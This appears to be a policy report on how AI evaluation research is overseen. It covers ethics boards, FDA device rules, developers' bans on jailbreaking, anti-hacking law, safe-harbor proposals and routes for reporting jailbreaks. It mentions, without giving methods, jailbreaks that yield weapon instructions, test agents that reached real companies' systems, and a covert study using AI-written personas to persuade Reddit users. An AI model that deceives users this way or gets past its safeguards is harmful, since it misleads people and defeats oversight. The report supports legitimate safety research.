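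Zhang and colleagues left out operational detail that could help someone misuse biology and published only aggregated results. They justify publication by arguing that hiding the finding would leave governments and biosecurity experts unprepared. The argument is reasonable, but unlike Hong and colleagues, they name no outside board that assessed it.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two larger studies, proposes combining them. A beginner would plan an experiment with a chatbot, and trained staff or an automated laboratory would carry it out. This would remove most of the physical obstacles that stopped Hong's volunteers, and most of the risk to participants, who would work at a desk. An IRB might therefore give the study a light review, even though it would resemble a real threat more closely than either earlier study did.

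### Dangers to society

Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when assessing a study's risks. Elisa Hurley, then head of an association for research-ethics professionals, explained in PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022) that an IRB may count the value of new knowledge as a benefit but may not count the harm that someone could do with it.

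If the laboratory study finds a way of questioning chatbots that triples beginners' success, the IRB can treat this as a valuable finding that helps justify the risk to volunteers. It should not reject the study because a terrorist might read the paper. It barely considers bystanders, because the regulation requires that risks *to subjects* be reasonable. A biosafety committee would consider an accidental release from the laboratory, but its job is containment, and it has no way to stop the information in a published paper from spreading.

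The rule against weighing long-range effects has a sensible purpose. The regulation's example of such an effect is a study's influence on public policy. If committees could weigh such effects, they could block a study of drug laws because they disliked the reform it might encourage. A small committee of generalists would also be poor at predicting how strangers will use a discovery. These arguments are much stronger for policy research than for a study that might yield usable instructions for causing harm, where publication could lead more directly to injury.

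"Long-range" is vague, and a committee could reasonably decide that a volunteer who leaves with a dangerous skill and uses it a month later is a near-term risk. But an IRB that ignored the wider danger would be following its instructions. Hurley's example of harm from AI is a hospital algorithm that treated past spending as a measure of medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. The harm fell on patients the finished algorithm was used on, and protecting the people whose data trained it would not have prevented that harm.

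### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich committee identified the main problems with an AI study but had no power to make the researchers fix them. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers secretly used AI-written comments to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. They posted more than a thousand comments. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

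A faculty ethics committee assessed the project in April 2024. According to the university, the researchers presented four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, one of them on Reddit. The committee called the Reddit study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

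This advice was not binding. Swiss law requires official approval for research on diseases and the human body, but not for an experiment in online persuasion. The forum's moderators said the researchers also changed their plan after the review, switching from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Many users were furious, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers then chose not to publish.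 The faculty committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments.

A US IRB with authority over the study could have enforced all of the Swiss committee's advice, and the researchers would have needed its permission to personalise the arguments. But it might have waived consent, which IRBs can do for low-risk studies that would be impracticable otherwise. Covert persuasion is hard to test on people who know about it. If the IRB had judged the risk to be as small as the university did, it might have approved much the same experiment.

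### Testers as people at risk

Red-teamers can spend months getting a model to produce descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide. There is little direct evidence of how this affects them, and most of the related evidence concerns people in similar jobs. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In 2023 Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI told Time magazine of lasting distress. Red-teaming may be worse in one respect, because testers have to invent the abuse as well as read it.

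Anthropic, however, reported in 2022 that crowdworkers who attacked its early models enjoyed the task and felt they were helping to make AI less harmful. It had warned them about the content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance. But a survey of willing participants is weak evidence about those who quit or people who do the work full time.

Guidance for testers also appears patchy. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 22 practitioners, cites earlier research that found people writing red-teaming prompts had to make difficult judgements without clear guidance or support. This finding concerns working conditions rather than distress, but isolated workers are probably less likely to get help.

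Legal protection depends on whether the tester counts as a worker or as a research subject. US employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This standard suits dangers such as faulty machinery much better than the psychological harm of reading about torture for a year, and it generally doesn't cover independent contractors, who do much of this work. An IRB would ask for warnings, the freedom to stop and perhaps access to counselling, but only if the researchers were studying the testers. Someone who volunteers for a study for one afternoon can therefore have more formal protection than a contractor who does similar work for a year.

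Evaluators could easily narrow this gap. They could offer every red-teamer, whatever their contract, confidential counselling, limits on consecutive hours with the worst material, and the right to refuse a topic without losing pay. To begin supplying the missing evidence, they could also survey testers over time, including those who leave, and submit the survey to an IRB.

### Delay, expertise and choice of reviewer

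Committee review makes researchers write down, before anyone is hurt, what could go wrong and show their plan to people who do not need the study to succeed. In the United States, the committee's decision can also be binding. These are advantages in a field where a small team may otherwise design a study, run it and judge its ethics alone.

Committee review slows studies down. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing an uplift study, getting it approved, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Sixteen practitioners told a RAND-led team that results are hard to interpret and apply because AI systems change fast and users' skills keep changing too, according to an abstract published by Signature Science (2026), a firm that designs such tests. Review is only part of the delay, but it can determine whether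 a study is possible before a release. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, which is too little time for most full committees to meet.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by seeking advance approval for a standard study that they will repeat with each new model. The committee would set limits on tasks, materials and volunteers, and the evaluator would return only if it wanted to exceed them. This would suit written tasks better than laboratory work, where a more capable model might lead a beginner to try something the committee had not foreseen.

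Lack of expertise is harder to fix. In 2024, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees IRBs, held a workshop on the subject, which it recorded in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, worried about giving more work to overburdened committees that would probably not understand the issues. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech thought that IRBs probably reach inconsistent decisions about studies that feed personal data into AI tools. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind said that surprisingly few AI projects with human participants go to an IRB at all.

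A committee can hire an adviser, but it has to know enough to realise it needs one. Duke University's health system instead has a specialist committee that reviews every algorithm that could affect patient care and gives most attention to those it considers riskiest. Researchers there can still consult the IRB. Few independent evaluators could afford such a committee alone, but several could share one.

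Letting evaluators choose their reviewer worsens the problem of weak expertise, because they can pick a committee that does not know which questions to ask. It would help if evaluators named the committee in every paper, summarised the conditions it set and reported any earlier rejection. None of the three biology studies reports whether another committee had turned it down, and no rule required this disclosure.

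Evaluators need a second review, alongside the IRB's, that covers dangers to society. The advisory board that Hong and colleagues set up is a useful precedent, though it would be more convincing without funders' representatives. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes let researchers register sensitive study plans in a secure database, where independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection begins. Those reviewers could also consider what a malicious reader would learn from the results. This arrangement would give government bodies some influence over research that may embarrass governments or companies they favour, so the reviewers should be able to advise against publication but not forbid it.

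## Review that depends on the product, and what all three models miss

Even when no funder or institution requires a study to go to a committee, the study can still need approval if the AI system it tests is legally a medical device. This kind of review depends on what the product is for, so it applies to both donor-funded and federally funded projects. It covers therapy chatbots and diagnostic software fairly well but hardly covers most other AI testing.

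### When software becomes a device

US law counts a product as a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body other than as a drug does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can infer that intention from a company's statements, the product's design and how it reaches customers, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for the agency's advisers. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while one sold for drafting emails generally is not, even if many customers use it to talk about their depression.

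In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of health software from the definition, such as billing systems and lifestyle apps that make no claims about disease. The exclusion that matters most for AI covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (federal agencies now use that term for AI) lists four conditions:

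1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's details or published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

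A chatbot that suggests treatments to doctors and cites its guidelines might meet all four conditions. It would lose the exclusion if it read X-rays or advised patients directly. The fourth condition is hard to apply to language models, because a model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It generally will not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA does not define that term. The change is modest, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that the agency kept many of its existing policies. FDA's commissioner presented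 the guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

Some products are legally devices but pose so little risk that FDA chooses not to regulate them. One example in its briefing is an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping technique for the day.

### What a device study requires

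FDA's main rules for testing devices on people, *Investigational Device Exemptions* (eCFR, Part 812), apply to research that aims to determine whether a device is safe or effective. If a nonprofit uses donations to test a therapy chatbot on a hundred people with depression before FDA has authorised the product, it needs an IRB's approval and every participant's informed consent.

The IRB must also consider whether the chatbot poses a "significant risk", which here means a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The answer depends on the study as well as the software. A chatbot that teaches breathing exercises to mildly anxious students probably poses no such risk, but the same chatbot might if it replaced a therapist for people who had recently attempted suicide.

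If the risk is not significant, the study can begin once the IRB approves it, but the nonprofit must label the product as experimental, monitor the work and keep records. If the risk is significant, the nonprofit must also apply to FDA. The study may start 30 days after FDA receives the application unless the agency responds sooner, according to West Virginia University's *Research Involving Investigational Devices and HUDs*. FDA can overrule an IRB that rated the risk too low. An application can run to thousands of pages, and preparing it can delay a study by many months, Evans (2025) warns in *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*.

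The application partly solves the problem of researchers shopping around for a lenient IRB. It must name every IRB that the sponsor has asked or will ask to review the study and state what each decided. A sponsor of a lower-risk study files no application, so FDA would not routinely see this list.

An outside evaluator may struggle with other parts of the form, which require a description of how the manufacturer made the device and controlled its quality. Someone testing another company's chatbot may not know this. A rule meant to protect patients could therefore make the evaluator depend on the developer's willingness to share information.

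Some studies are exempt from most of Part 812. For example, researchers can test a diagnostic chatbot without applying to FDA if, among other conditions, the test is noninvasive and a doctor confirms each diagnosis by an established method. FDA's separate rules on consent and IRBs can still apply. Researchers who ignore a requirement risk a public warning letter, civil penalties, seizure of the product or, in extreme cases, prosecution, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use*. Few donors or university committees could impose comparable sanctions.

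### Why most tests of chatbots fall outside

Most outside evaluators test general-purpose models, which developers do not sell as treatments. FDA acknowledges in its briefing that the large models inside medical products "may not themselves be medical devices". When the agency's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss AI for mental health, the chair opened by saying they would not focus on broadly available tools. But according to FDA's summary of the meeting, two academics told the advisers that people widely use such tools for mental-health support and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

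The tester's purpose can complicate this. NIH tells its own researchers that an AI system intended for diagnosis or treatment may be an investigational device if it is the focus of their study. A nonprofit that gave depressed patients an ordinary chatbot to see whether their symptoms improved might therefore come under Part 812, even if the developer had never made a medical claim. This is uncertain because intended use normally depends on whoever is responsible for the product's labelling, rather than on an evaluator, so a careful nonprofit would ask FDA before starting the study.

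A test with no patients raises no such doubt. If red-teamers pretend to be suicidal and record the chatbot's replies, the study has no subject in the ordinary sense, even if the chatbot is a device. An MIT team described a similar method to FDA's advisers, which uses simulated patients to test a chatbot in rare and dangerous situations. The team also asked FDA to make companies give independent researchers a technical connection for running such tests. Device-based review requires a company to produce evidence about its product but gives outsiders no right to check it.

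Tests on old medical records are an exception. The Common Rule generally does not cover records that researchers cannot trace to a person. But NIH reads FDA's rules as treating the data itself as a human subject, so a study that uses anonymous records to develop software that predicts disease would need IRB review, even while the model is still being trained. That reading could apply to an academic who runs a diagnostic model on a hospital's archived cases. The interpretation is cautious, because Part 812's definition of a subject mentions a person's specimens but not their data. Lauren Hartsmith, a compliance consultant interviewed for CITI Program's *AI and Software in Research*, nevertheless expects AI projects to fall under FDA's rules unusually early, because developers need so much human data before they have a working product.

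FDA has not settled how it will treat chatbots and similar systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that proposes rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices, and everything else depends on that. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished product, not the general-purpose model inside it. The model's developer could choose to file technical information with FDA and let manufacturers refer to it. If evaluators could use these files too, their applications would be easier, but the developer would still decide who had permission.

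FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that the paper is not even draft guidance. Formal policy could take years. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But FDA has given at least two systems that draft chest X-ray reports a designation meant to speed their development and review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

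### The same gap in brain research

Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, found much the same gap in studies that use portable brain scanners. A low-field MRI machine cost about $250,000 in 2023 and can go into a school, shop or courtroom. That lets people outside medicine study brains. Evans gives the example of a company that scans people's brains to prove that they prefer its peanut butter. Many such researchers have no federal funding, so the Common Rule may not cover them, and they do not work for a health care provider, so US medical privacy rules may not either.

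Device law offers a partial backstop because Part 812 applies to anyone anywhere, but it does not cover every study that uses a device. In Evans's examples, an art professor who scans volunteers' brains to make a collage would not need FDA's permission, and neither would researchers looking for a link between brain structure and fashion choices, if they use the scanner safely. An educational researcher who scans children to study learning disabilities might need permission, because the scans would serve as a diagnosis by someone with no medical training.

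AI evaluation has weaker fallback oversight than this. A brain scanner is a medical device, so FDA can intervene if a study uses it in a seriously risky way, whatever the study's topic. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a medical device, so FDA may have no authority to act on a hazardous test of one. Chatbots are also far cheaper than scanners, so many more people can run such tests.

Even where FDA has authority, it may not know that a study is happening. Congress designed the agency to oversee a fairly small number of large companies, which mostly cooperate. Someone who builds a scanner in a garage may never have heard of Part 812, and FDA would need a warrant to inspect the garage. Evans concludes that voluntary codes might protect people just as well as mandatory rules that nobody pays to enforce. That is plausible for hobbyists who want to behave well, but a code does little to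 restrain careless ones.

Evans also describes how a study of some people's brains can reveal things about similar people who never took part, or stigmatise a whole group. Consent cannot prevent this harm, and IRBs largely overlook it.

### States that cover all research on people

A few states have closed the funding gap. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* (FindLaw) requires anyone who conducts research on people to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply. A donor-funded uplift study in Baltimore therefore needs IRB review unless it falls into an exempt category. Virginia also requires committee review of much privately funded research, while California's narrower law mainly covers medical experiments.

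Maryland's 2002 law requires IRBs to show their minutes, with confidential material removed, to anyone who asks, according to the Maryland Attorney General. The federal rules don't require this. A journalist could therefore use the Maryland law to find out what a committee thought of an AI study. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop unlawful research, unless a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted, under the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*.

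Maryland's law extends the federal rules to more people without changing what they cover. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised the governor before the law took effect that research exempt under the federal regulations would remain exempt in Maryland. Researchers still need a reasonable process for deciding whether an exemption applies. The law also uses the federal definition of a human subject, so a test without one needs no review under the law. If an evaluator in California recruits volunteers in Maryland over the internet, it is not obvious that the research takes place in Maryland.

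### Four studies compared

The four studies in this table are hypothetical. Each takes place in a US state without a law like Maryland's, and none has federal funding.

| Constructed study | Funder-based review | Institutional review | Device-based review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit uses donations to test whether a chatbot helps a hundred beginners plan a laboratory procedure | Only if the donor asks for it | Only if the nonprofit chooses to hire a committee | No, because the chatbot has no medical purpose |
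| A university uses its own money to test whether a chatbot can change students' political views | No outside funder to require it | Probably, under the university's own policy | No, because a political view is not a disease |
| A nonprofit uses donations to test an unauthorised therapy chatbot on people with depression | Only if the donor asks for it | The nonprofit must find an IRB, because device law requires one | Yes, with FDA's permission too if the risk is significant |
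| A nonprofit uses donations to test whether AI agents can break into practice computers, with no human participants | Only if the donor asks for it | Usually none, because there are no volunteers or organisms to protect | No, because the agents have no medical purpose |

Moving the uplift study to Maryland or funding it with a federal grant would make the federal rules apply to it. The nonprofit could do both with the hacking test, running it at a university in Baltimore on federal money, and still have no legal duty to show the plan to a committee. The test has no human subjects, so the Common Rule doesn't apply, and no biological agent, so the dual-use policy doesn't cover it.

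The people most at risk never enrolled in the study, so the usual rules do not treat them as its subjects. If the practice network has an unnoticed link to the internet, an agent may attack a hospital or a small business. In several developers' tests in 2026, agents reached real companies' systems. Other laws may punish the evaluator afterwards, but none of these three kinds of review would require anyone to check the network beforehand.

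The evaluator could bring in an IRB by also measuring how well one of its staff supervised the agents. The IRB would then ask about the supervisor's consent, privacy and stress, but would have no particular reason to ask which systems the agents could reach.

### Making danger the trigger

Governments could instead require review because an activity is dangerous, whoever pays for it and whether or not it involves volunteers. The United States already does this for some pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, almost anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin must register, pass FBI background checks and accept inspections. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the programme as a model for regulating AI. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, and by late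 2021 it had stopped about ten hazardous experiments. These figures suggest that it caught some real problems, but they cannot show how many accidents it prevented.

An inspector can easily tell whether a laboratory holds a pathogen on the programme's list, but the list's weakness is that it may omit a newly engineered pathogen that is more dangerous. Canada therefore has a list but also requires laboratories that do potentially dangerous work with pathogens to get a licence, for which they must assess the risks of their research from planning to publication. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour a similar combination for AI, but concede that experts can disagree widely about a danger that does not yet exist.

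Their proposal is mainly about the development of AI, but some people would apply a similar idea to safety research. A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, asks whether researchers who give an AI system dangerous abilities should take special precautions, as biologists should when they make a virus more transmissible. The post also notes a difficulty, which is that someone may have to build a system with a dangerous ability to find out whether a detector can spot it.

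The comparison to gain-of-function research works best when researchers change a model, for instance by training it to deceive people in order to study deception. It works much less well for ordinary evaluation, because a benchmark run measures what a model can already do without changing it, whereas a gain-of-function experiment creates a pathogen that did not exist before. One commenter on the post notes that the biological term refers to a few specific functions, such as infecting new hosts, and would not cover a bacterium that gained the ability to make insulin. AI has no such agreed list. Almost every new model is better at finding flaws in software, a skill that helps defenders as well as attackers.

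A trigger based on a model's abilities is also circular, because evaluators run the test to find out what those abilities are. The conditions of the test are easier to judge in advance. A rule could require outside review whenever an evaluator gives an agent tools for attacking computers, or asks a model with its safeguards off for instructions that could cause mass casualties. Most benchmark runs would need no review. The rule should apply even if the evaluator believes the agent cannot reach the internet, because that belief may be a mistake that a reviewer needs to catch.

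The reviewers would have to understand networks and weapons, and ordinary IRBs are unlikely to volunteer. When the US health department proposed that committees weigh public benefit against privacy before allowing research on medical records without consent, many IRBs objected that they were unqualified. The department weakened the requirement in 2000 and dropped it in 2002.

A government reviewer would also face a constitutional problem. Evans argues that federal agencies would raise serious free-speech concerns if they suppressed research they considered misguided, and that the United States relied on private IRBs partly to avoid this. The first half of the rule proposed here, about releasing attack software near other people's computers, would probably be easier to defend than the second, about which questions a researcher may put to a chatbot. A legislature could therefore start by regulating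 hacking agents.

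## Legal permission to test and to report flaws

A researcher can have a committee's approval, a donor's money and a careful plan and still lose access to a model on the first day of testing. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, so outsiders can reach them only through accounts that the developers may close. Developers' terms generally forbid the attacks that red-teamers specialise in. Developers often tolerate them anyway, but a tester has no reliable way to know in advance. (Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home avoids most of this problem, though the licence may still set limits.)

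### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

Much red-teaming is a search for jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model produces something its safeguards should block. All three companies restrict this testing in their standard terms.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Users also may not extract answers automatically or get around rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send. Read literally, the rule on extraction forbids even a harmless automated benchmark run on the ChatGPT website. Testers who need automation normally pay for OpenAI's programming interface instead. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* allows business customers to extract data through permitted channels but also bans bypassing safeguards.

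Anthropic and Google make exceptions for testers they have approved. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since July 30, ban jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting" outside Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. Under its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google may also make exceptions for scientific work, but researchers cannot count on one before they start testing.

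The usual penalty is losing the account. Anthropic may slow, limit, suspend or close an account on suspicion of a violation alone. OpenAI and Google let users appeal, but each company hears appeals against its own decisions. Google can suspend a whole Google Account, so a red-teamer could also lose years of email. Using a different account to get around an Anthropic ban is a further violation. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, though presumably very few belonged to researchers.

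However, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

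Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check them. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The rules' larger effect may be on what people choose to study. In the group's experience, researchers wait for someone else to go first, or test milder attacks than the ones that worry them most. The group concedes that its sample leaves out people whom the rules deterred altogether.

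### Anti-hacking law

A developer can sue a tester for breaking its terms, but it would probably struggle to show much financial loss if the tester only made a chatbot say something terrible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is a more serious threat. Under the Act, it is a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. A company can also sue under the Act, usually if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

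The law is unsettled on whether a jailbreak counts as unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database by looking up a licence plate for money had not exceeded authorised access, because his job gave him permission to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who types a forbidden question is probably using access they already have. The Court did not decide whether written terms alone can limit access under the Act.

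A tester's legal risk rises sharply after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had accessed Facebook without authorisation when it continued after Facebook demanded in a letter that it stop. A tester who opens a new account after receiving a similar letter from an AI developer would be in a much worse legal position than one who had only ignored the terms. An attack that reaches other customers' data would also look far more like ordinary hacking than a jailbreak does.

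Longpre and colleagues cite one sign that developers might use such arguments. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. OpenAI said this in its defense and had not brought a hacking claim, but the accusation might still alarm a small research group.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its policy protects someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not stop companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges under state law.

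The policy also fits AI testing imperfectly. A trick that reveals another user's conversations exposes a security flaw, but a chatbot that gives racist hiring advice may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it when the company launched its own framework in January 2026.

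### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Someone can violate it without copying anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions, and security researchers have one.

AI researchers sought a similar exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would include tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, argued that fear of liability was deterring researchers. It cited an open letter with more than 350 signatures, according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Opponents replied that the petitioners had not identified any digital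 lock on a generative AI system that they needed to break, according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the Copyright Office, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties arose from "third-party control of online platforms", not section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She accepted that the research mattered but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives a second reason for the refusal, that there was too little evidence that the section deterred anyone.

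Although researchers did not get the exemption they sought, the final rule clarified that common AI red-teaming methods do not violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Courts need not follow the Office's reading, but a developer claiming a violation would have to argue against it. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

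Perlmutter's diagnosis seems right, because an exemption would have ruled out one kind of lawsuit but left every developer free to close a researcher's account. Only developers, or a legislature willing to restrict them, can change that.

### Britain and the European Union

British law is stricter as written. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, whatever the motive. The Act had no defence for researchers when passed, but in December 2025 the security minister said the government was looking at creating one.

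An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to punish serious unauthorised access to computer systems, but its preamble states that breaking a website's terms should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. National laws vary, and since 2023 Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws uninvited, provided they mean no harm, do no more than necessary, report promptly and do not publish without the national cybersecurity centre's consent. The Belgian law concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

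None of this entitles a European tester to an account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on bypassing safeguards as the American version.

### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects researchers from penalties if they keep to stated conditions. In 2024, when many companies already offered one for conventional security research, Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this protection to research on any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids. A company that agrees not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so they asked developers to promise not to do either.

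Under the legal promise, the developer would not threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

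Under the technical promise, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would not restrict a project on the grounds that the findings might hurt the company. Researchers could apply for access through an independent and timely review, appeal against a suspension, and get their accounts back if the developer had suspended them by mistake.

Researchers would accept duties in return, borrowed from the rules of engagement that companies already set for security testers:

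- They test only the systems that the developer has listed, without disrupting them or destroying data.
- They report what they find promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if releasing them would be illegal.
- They do not go looking for other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over this, so their promise offers almost no protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. They wanted a standard under which researchers could defend their conduct in court afterwards. They also suggested that universities or nonprofits approve researchers for access in advance, or that an independent body review account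 suspensions. A university that approved a researcher would be responsible for any misuse of that access.

A company can waive only its own legal claims. It cannot stop a prosecutor or another company from taking legal action, and it cannot make illegal material legal to produce. Longpre and colleagues therefore also wanted governments to give clear guidance on such material and, where appropriate, protection from prosecution.

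### What developers adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Other developers did less, and in February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, went further. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who keep to conditions similar to those above. They generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise applies to evaluators whom the signatory has given access for monitoring a model after release, so it does little for those who test without that access.

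HackerOne published its *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* in January 2026. Any organisation that runs a reporting programme on HackerOne's platform can adopt the standard text, which covers tests of behaviour specific to AI systems, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. HackerOne has a separate text for conventional security research, and an organisation can adopt either or both. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if third parties do.

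HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* comes close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for on who judges good faith. The organisation should not decide alone, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices in the field, but HackerOne names nobody to settle the dispute.

The framework has two other gaps. HackerOne describes the promise as protection from legal action, which does not oblige an adopter to keep a tester's account open. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the promise also covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts the framework for a customer-service chatbot built on Claude. The bank can authorise attacks on its own product, but Anthropic has promised nothing about attacks on the underlying model, so a jailbreak the bank welcomes could still breach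 Anthropic's terms.

### The routes for reporting a jailbreak

Reporting a flaw to the developer is often harder than finding it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the routes for reporting jailbreaks and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had set up definite ones (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work for AI safety organisations, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers before release.

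| Route | Who can use it | Terms and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Applicants the company accepts | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings; Anthropic's applies even after a fix |
| Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid, but testers may publish once they have agreed the timing and may tell other affected developers |
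| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No way to describe the method and no assurance that Google will act |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No assurance of a reply |

Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceXAI address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. A report like that should have reached a person, though one unanswered email does not show how the company treats reports in general.

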